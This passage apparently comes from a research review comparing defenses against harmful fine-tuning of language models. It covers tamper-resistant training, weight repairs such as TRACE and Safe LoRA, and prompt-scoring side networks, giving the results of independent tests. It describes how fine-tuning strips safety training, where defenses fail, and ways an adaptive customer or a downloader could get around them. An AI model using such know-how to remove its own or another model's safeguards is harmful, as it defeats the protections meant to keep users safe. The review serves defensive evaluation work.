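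Filtering training data seems to work for technical knowledge but not for general behavior. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removing toxic text does not create a lasting tendency to refuse harmful requests. Insults and simple scams require little specialized knowledge, and a model can probably work out how to write them from ordinary text.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the pretraining data and also trained the model against unwanted knowledge during pretraining, using medical knowledge as the test case. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model trained only with filtering. Only the developers have tested this method so far.

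### Results for each method

The table lists each method with its developers' main result and what happened when others fine-tuned the hardened model. Arrows go from the result without hardening to the result with it, unless the cell says otherwise. "None known" marks methods that apparently only their developers have tested this way, and a dash means there is no comparable figure. For these methods, the cost comes from the developers' own tests.

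| Method | Developers' claim | Independent tester | Outcome | Cost in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | harmful score 52.6% → 42.8% | Antibody's developers (rivals) | 33.6% → 40.9%, worse than plain safety training | about 2 points on SST2 in its own tests |
| T-Vaccine | harmful score 30.9% → 15.0% | Hossain and colleagues | at least 0.70 on Llama models | MMLU-Pro from about 40% to 8% on Llama models |
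| Booster | harmful score 33.7% → 8.3% | Hossain and colleagues | little effect in the full test; 0.56 → 0.07 on one model in the weakened test | 8 to 14 points on MMLU-Pro for Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| CTRL | less harm after malicious fine-tuning | Hossain and colleagues | at least 0.70 on Llama models | MMLU-Pro from about 40% to 8% on Llama models |
| RSN-Tune | safety survives harmless fine-tuning | Hossain and colleagues | no effect found | — |
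| TAR | WMDP biosecurity accuracy after attacks 35.2%, against 70.5% with no defense | Qi and colleagues; Hossain and colleagues | above 60% in the best repeated runs; StrongREJECT 0.85 → 0.79 on one of three models | GSM8K 74.4% → 4.8% |
| RepNoise | harmfulness after attacks at most 0.13, against up to 0.74 | Qi and colleagues | almost as harmful as the undefended model in the worst runs | about 1 point on MMLU in its own tests |
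| Circuit breakers | jailbreak success 38.1% → 3.8% | Hossain and colleagues | refusals no more durable than with no defense | at most about 5 points on MMLU-Pro |
| ReFAT, LAT | resistance to disturbed activations | Hossain and colleagues (one developed LAT) | refusals no more durable than with no defense | at most about 5 points on MMLU-Pro |
| CRL | embedding attacks 29% → 5% | none fully independent; Hossain and colleagues include two of its developers | 0.85 with or without it after harmful attacks; 0.35 → 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning | almost none |
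| SDD | answers with the worst rating 80.0% → 0% | Hossain and colleagues | within 0.04 of no defense | irrelevant answers to harmful questions |
| MLAC | blocks one task in a tiny model | TAR's developers (rivals) | training diverged on a large model | — |
| Pretraining filter (*Deep Ignorance*) | resists up to 10,000 steps | Rosati and colleagues (rivals) | most of the advantage disappeared under a modified attack | none found on unrelated subjects |
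| Antibody | harmful score 23.9% → 1.2% | none known | — | none on math |
| VaccineBooster | safer content than either disturbance alone | none known | — | — |
| LoX | harmful score after Alpaca 32% → 9% | none known | — | less than 1 point on math |
| PATCHER | harmful score 56.0% → 18.2% | none known | — | — |
| AntiDote | harmful score 38.6% → 7.4% | none known | — | almost none on ordinary tasks |
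| SEAM | harmful score 78.5% → 1.5% at one learning rate | none known | — | — |
| CTRAP | harmful score 39.4% → 5.2% | none known | — | within 1 point on average |
| SpecDef | fine-tuning breaks down within about 13 steps | none known | — | blocks harmless fine-tuning too |
| DETER | over 20 times as much text to relearn as with filtering alone | none known | — | — |

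## How the repairs perform when others run them

Most outside tests of repairs come from people proposing a repair of their own, who have little reason to spend time getting the best out of the older methods they compare it with. Settings borrowed from an earlier paper may not suit the new model or data. The choice of data can also favor the new method. *SafeTuneBed* looked at 24 defenses and found that the developers of more than 60% had chosen a combination of datasets that nobody else used. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, say that researchers usually run each experiment only once, with fixed settings, because computing is expensive. A rival's test is more convincing when it favors the older method, or when several rivals find the same weakness.

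### TRACE's comparison

Li and colleagues compared TRACE, their patch trained on a model that is losing its safety, with five other repairs. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B for five passes over each customer's data. Some customers submitted only harmful examples, either 100 from ShadowAlignment, 500 from PureBad or 1,000 from SafeRLHF. Others mixed PureBad with ordinary data for summarizing dialogues, writing SQL database queries or solving math problems.

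The table gives safety rates, meaning the percentage of answers to StrongREJECT's harmful prompts that a classifier judged safe. Each cell lists the rates for the three datasets in the order above.

| Repair | Llama, harmful data only | Llama, mixed data | Qwen, harmful data only | Qwen, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18, 10, 11 | 11, 20, 12 | 3, 5, 2 | 2, 4, 1 |
| RESTA | 99, 15, 8 | 13, 21, 21 | 10, 3, 3 | 30, 4, 50 |
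| EnchTable | 100, 16, 10 | 14, 21, 22 | 10, 21, 4 | 24, 5, 44 |
| One-example retraining | 100, 67, 13 | 47, 35, 33 | 36, 53, 2 | 24, 7, 40 |
| Safe LoRA | 18, 8, 23 | 83, 93, 92 | 4, 53, 38 | 86, 68, 99 |
| Safe Delta | 18, 12, 15 | 98, 98, 98 | 44, 15, 21 | 100, 100, 100 |
| TRACE | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 98, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 98, 94, 100 |

RESTA, EnchTable and one-example retraining all repaired Llama after it was trained on 100 harmful examples, but failed almost completely after 1,000. For one-example retraining, the success matches its developers' own result, which also came from a model trained on 100 harmful examples. The three harmful datasets differ in content as well as size, so size may not be the only reason for the failures.

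RESTA's vector itself seems to be a large part of the problem. RESTA adds the same vector to every model, so its correction may be too weak for the damage, but EnchTable scales its vector to the size of the fine-tuning change and did no better on Llama. When Li and colleagues replaced RESTA's vector with TRACE's patch and tried a range of strengths, one setting gave 97.8% safe answers for a harmful customer and a summarization score of 46.3% for a harmless one. With RESTA's own vector, the safest setting gave 74.4% and 6.3%.

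Safe LoRA and Safe Delta show the opposite pattern, failing on purely harmful data and doing well on mixtures. Both remove parts of the fine-tuning update instead of adding a separate correction. Li and colleagues suggest that training on a task and harmful data together changes the weights more, and that Safe Delta therefore removes more of the update. In another experiment that supports this explanation, they raised the number of passes over ShadowAlignment from 5 to 30. Safe Delta's safety rate on Qwen rose from 44% to 83%, while the rate for one-example retraining fell from 36% to 23%.

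Removing so much of the update can also undo the task improvement the customer paid for. The next table gives task scores for summaries, SQL and math, in that order, after training on the mixed data.

| Repair | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47, 76, 40 | 50, 77, 59 |
| RESTA | 48, 76, 43 | 49, 78, 63 |
| EnchTable | 48, 77, 43 | 50, 78, 64 |
| One-example retraining | 47, 75, 40 | 49, 77, 58 |
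| Safe LoRA | 8, 49, 33 | 50, 90, 67 |
| Safe Delta | 37, 69, 2 | 44, 61, 78 |
| TRACE | 47, 77, 40 | 50, 78, 57 |

Safe Delta made Llama safe but cut its math score from 40% to 2%. Safe LoRA made Llama's summaries nearly useless, yet it kept or improved every score on Qwen. Repairs could also hurt performance for customers whose data was all harmless. Llama's SQL score fell from 81% to 53% with Safe LoRA and to 19% with one-example retraining. TRACE stayed within two points of the unrepaired model everywhere.

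The comparison was not entirely fair to the older methods. Li and colleagues ran RESTA at a strength of 1, twice the setting its developers used, and tried other strengths for only two customers. They also fine-tuned all the weights, whereas Safe LoRA's developers worked mainly with LoRA.

The safety rates are also uncertain. For the models trained on PureBad, the classifiers judged at most 10% of the unrepaired answers safe. When Li and colleagues used a GPT model with StrongREJECT's own scoring rules, it counted 58% of the unrepaired answers as refusals. A refusal should be safe, so at least one of these measures must be very inaccurate. TRACE did well on both measures, and the GPT model counted 94% to 100% of its answers as refusals. The other repairs have only classifier results, so they may have failed less completely than the table suggests.

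### Where other rivals agree

Djuhera and colleagues reran RESTA and Safe LoRA for comparison with SafeMERGE, which merges only the layers that fail Safe LoRA's test. They fine-tuned with LoRA on harmless data, which damaged safety much less than the fine-tuning in TRACE's experiments. The table averages harmful answers on DirectHarm across two Llama and two Qwen models, each fine-tuned on math and on biomedical questions.

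| Model | Harmful answers, Llama | Harmful answers, Qwen | Task accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.2% | 16.2% | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 23.0% | 23.4% | 70.3% |
| RESTA | 8.9% | 17.8% | 62.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 13.2% | 19.6% | 71.0% |
| SafeMERGE | 8.4% | 9.5% | 71.0% |

RESTA restored most of the lost safety but erased about five-sixths of the gain on the task. On math, Qwen-2.5 scored 54.6% originally, 77.0% after fine-tuning and 56.3% after RESTA. The RESTA paper had reported an average relative loss of only 2.4%. Two other papers on rival methods, LSSF and EnchTable, also reported large task losses with RESTA, while the IRR paper reported high safety and only moderate task losses. RESTA can evidently work well, but a provider can't assume that the same strength setting will suit a new model.

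Safe LoRA kept the whole task gain here but recovered only part of the safety, the reverse of its results on Llama with mixed data in TRACE's comparison. Much of the difference probably comes from the threshold that controls how much of an update Safe LoRA projects. The same threshold may barely change a light update but remove most of a heavy one.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, tested Antidote, Panacea and one-example retraining on models fine-tuned with LoRA. The fine-tuning data had 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from the sentiment task SST2. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the accuracy on SST2.

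| Model | No repair | Antidote | Panacea | One example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.4%, 92.4% | 1.6%, 84.8% | 6.4%, 89.8% | 3.9%, 90.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.4%, 92.8% | 0.8%, 88.3% | 5.6%, 91.4% | 2.8%, 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.2%, 94.6% | 1.9%, 93.2% | 2.4%, 94.5% | 1.4%, 93.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 49.4%, 95.2% | 7.1%, 92.9% | 37.9%, 92.9% | 15.1%, 92.8% |

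Only Mistral had lost much of its safety, so its row is the most informative. Antidote, which deletes the weights most active on harmful text, lowered Mistral's harmful score by more than 40 points. That is far better than the results in Antidote's own paper, probably because these models had already been through their publishers' safety training. Panacea, which adds a perturbation aimed at harmful behavior, helped Mistral much less. It raised the harmful score of Llama-3.1 fine-tuned on general instructions from 4.7% to 8.1%.

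Antidote made models safer but less accurate, cutting Llama-3.1's accuracy on news classification from 83.0% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on purely harmless SST2 data, the unrepaired Llama-3.1 had a harmful score of 1.6%. Antidote changed this to 1.5% and lowered accuracy by nearly eight points, while one-example retraining raised the harmful score to 3.4%. A provider that repaired every model without testing it first would make many honest customers' models worse for almost no benefit.

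One-example retraining had a more serious problem in another rival's test, where it made the models less accurate at their tasks. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two models, each fine-tuned separately on 12 harmless tasks. It lowered the average harmful score on the BeaverTails prompts from 22.4% to 0.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 19.2% to 4.9% for Qwen2-7B. But average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.0% for Llama and from 73.0% to 66.6% for Qwen.

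These averages combine very different results across tasks. Llama's accuracy hardly changed on yes-or-no questions or news classification, but it fell from 86.6% to 18.8% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and by more than 20 points on four other tasks. The method's developers had reported a loss of at most 0.3 points on summaries. TRACE's comparison confirmed that the method preserves performance on summaries, but it also found the collapse on SQL. Two rival groups therefore found that the method can severely damage performance on some tasks and not others, so a provider has to test the customer's own task after each repair.

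### Safe LoRA without a rival

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) at Canada's National Research Council tested Safe LoRA for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They were not promoting a defense. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four harmless tasks. For each model and task, they tried several LoRA settings and kept the most accurate version, because a customer would do the same.

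They selected the most accurate Safe LoRA version in the same way and compared how often the two answered 1,840 harmful prompts unsafely. Safe LoRA lowered the share of unsafe answers in ten of the 16 cases, barely changed it in two and raised it in four. On math, it made all four models safer and both Qwen models more accurate. Qwen3-4B's unsafe answers fell from 8.5% to 6.9%, and its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 79.1%. But after training on harder science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 6.7%, and its accuracy fell from 74.1% to 69.9%.

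Choosing the safest Safe LoRA version instead gave fewer unsafe answers than ordinary LoRA in 15 of the 16 cases, but it could undo most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B's math accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%, compared with 45.9% before fine-tuning.

Safe LoRA's most dramatic result is partly due to classifier errors. After training on ARC, where the right answer is a single letter, the classifier labeled 48.7% of Qwen3-4B's answers unsafe with LoRA and 5.8% with Safe LoRA. But the LoRA models had learned to answer everything with a letter, including harmful requests, and many of the answers labeled unsafe were these meaningless replies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend measuring coherence as well as safety.

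The choice of test prompts could also reverse a conclusion. After training on math, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails prompts selected for clearly harmful intent.

### Scoring prompts instead of changing the weights

If editing the weights might hurt performance on the customer's task, a provider can leave them unchanged and decide separately which prompts to refuse. HyperSafe, published in July 2026, adds a small side network that reads the fine-tuned model's activations and gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1. Prompts scoring above 0.5 get a refusal, and the unchanged model answers the rest.

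HyperSafe generates a separate side network for each customer. It runs 50 prompts from the customer's field through the fine-tuned model and averages the activations at each layer. A hypernetwork, trained beforehand on other fine-tuned models, turns these averages into the side network's weights in one pass. The side network adds 3% to 4% to the model's parameters.

Aliev and colleagues tested each side network on a task the hypernetwork had not seen in training. Harmful answers fell below 1% on all 12 tasks and on three sets of harmful prompts. Average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen. The largest losses were about 3.5 points, for Llama on news classification and general instructions, presumably because the scorer blocked some harmless prompts.

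A single shared side network might work nearly as well as one generated for each model. A side network generated for a LoRA model worked unchanged on a fully fine-tuned version, and leaving out the customer's own prompts lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points on average. The variety of the hypernetwork's training data mattered more. Without instruction-following datasets, the harmful score rose from 0.05% to 4.88%.

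SLDR also sorts prompts, but it sends the suspicious ones to a repaired copy of the model. The repair is a small LoRA correction to two layers, trained on 100 harmful prompts with safe answers. To decide whether to apply the correction, SLDR computes the average similarity between a prompt's activation and those of known harmful prompts, then subtracts the average similarity to those of harmless prompts. If the difference is above zero, as when the averages are 0.7 and 0.5, SLDR applies the correction. In the *SLDR* experiments, harmful scores were at most 0.2% on all four models, and accuracy stayed within about 0.1 points of the unrepaired model's.

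Only their developers have tested these two methods. The accuracy results come from ordinary task prompts, so they provide little evidence about false refusals. Both methods also depend on the provider running the extra component, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out. Without it, the model is as unsafe as it was before the repair.

### Careful training as a cheaper alternative

A repair is worth using only if it works better than training more carefully. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the damage from harmless data. They reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%, without hurting performance, by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps well. They counted any answer without certain refusal keywords as unsafe, and they tested only Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B.

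They also propose an exponential moving average, which keeps a running average of the weights during training:

θ̄ₜ = β·θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·θₜ

θₜ is the weights after step t, and β is close to 1. If β is 0.99, the current average is 2.00 and the new value is 1.50, the updated average is 1.995. An average that starts at the aligned weights changes slowly during training and stays closer to the aligned model. This resembles merging with the aligned model, except that the averaging happens during training.

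Other experiments confirm that fine-tuning settings strongly affect harmfulness. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, 16.1% of answers received the most harmful rating at the lowest learning rate and largest batch size they tested, compared with 46.4% at 2.5 times that rate and the smallest batch size. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless examples selected for how much they damage safety. Harmfulness rose once the learning rate exceeded 5 × 10⁻⁵, and they suggest a lower rate as a simple mitigation.

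The training settings may also explain why the damage before repair varies so much between experiments. In the SLDR experiments, which used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, Llama-3.1 had a harmful score of 1.6% after training on harmless data. In HyperSafe's, where the rate was 20 times as high, Llama-3 averaged 22.4%. The tasks and models differed too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

A low learning rate can reduce accuracy. *DataRx* (2026) found that the higher of two rates gave better results on most tasks, and it suggests that earlier studies that used low rates may have underestimated the danger. A customer who chooses settings by accuracy alone could therefore choose harmful ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results are more reassuring. Their models were usually most accurate after the last of five passes, and by then most were about as safe as the originals or safer, although safety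 had often fallen after the first pass or two.

For honest customers, the evidence favors trying careful training settings before any repair. These settings require no harmful data and no edits to the finished model. They are much less useful against a customer who deliberately submits harmful data, particularly if the service lets customers choose the learning rate and number of passes.

### Customers who adapt and models trained again

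No known test includes a customer who learns which repair the provider uses and designs training data to survive it. This gap is serious because defenses often fail once attackers take them into account. Li and colleagues exclude such customers from their work, arguing that submitting many fine-tuning jobs to find a successful one would cost too much. That is doubtful, because fine-tuning on a few hundred examples is cheap and a customer who found one dataset that worked could reuse it.

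The existing tests strengthen the attack but don't design it to defeat the repair. TRACE kept at least 98.7% of answers safe after up to 30 passes over harmful data. SLDR's harmful score stayed near zero when 90% of the training data was harmful. The closest to an adaptive test was one for one-example retraining, which worked even when the customer's data paired the repair's own question with a harmful answer. But its developers tried only that one conflict, and the customer did not search for data that would make the repair fail.

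There is also no known test of whether a model repaired by editing its weights stays safe through another round of fine-tuning. The closest evidence concerns repair by retraining. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) alternated harmful training and safety training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five rounds. They used ORPO, which trains a model to imitate preferred answers while making rejected ones less probable.

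Safety training worked in every round, but each new round of harmful training undid much of it. The model was a little less safe after each successive repair and a little less harmful after each successive attack, and its general ability declined modestly. In a separate experiment, some kinds of safety training made Gemma-2 less safe when earlier harmful training had barely affected it. RESTA had a similar effect on the medical Llama model in EnchTable's tests.

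A fine-tuning service that trains a model repeatedly can repair it after every round, but nobody appears to have tested whether this works for long. Adding RESTA's vector at a strength of 0.5 after each of four rounds would add twice the full vector in total, which could overshoot badly if the later rounds did little damage. A company that publishes a repaired model can't repair it again after others train it further.
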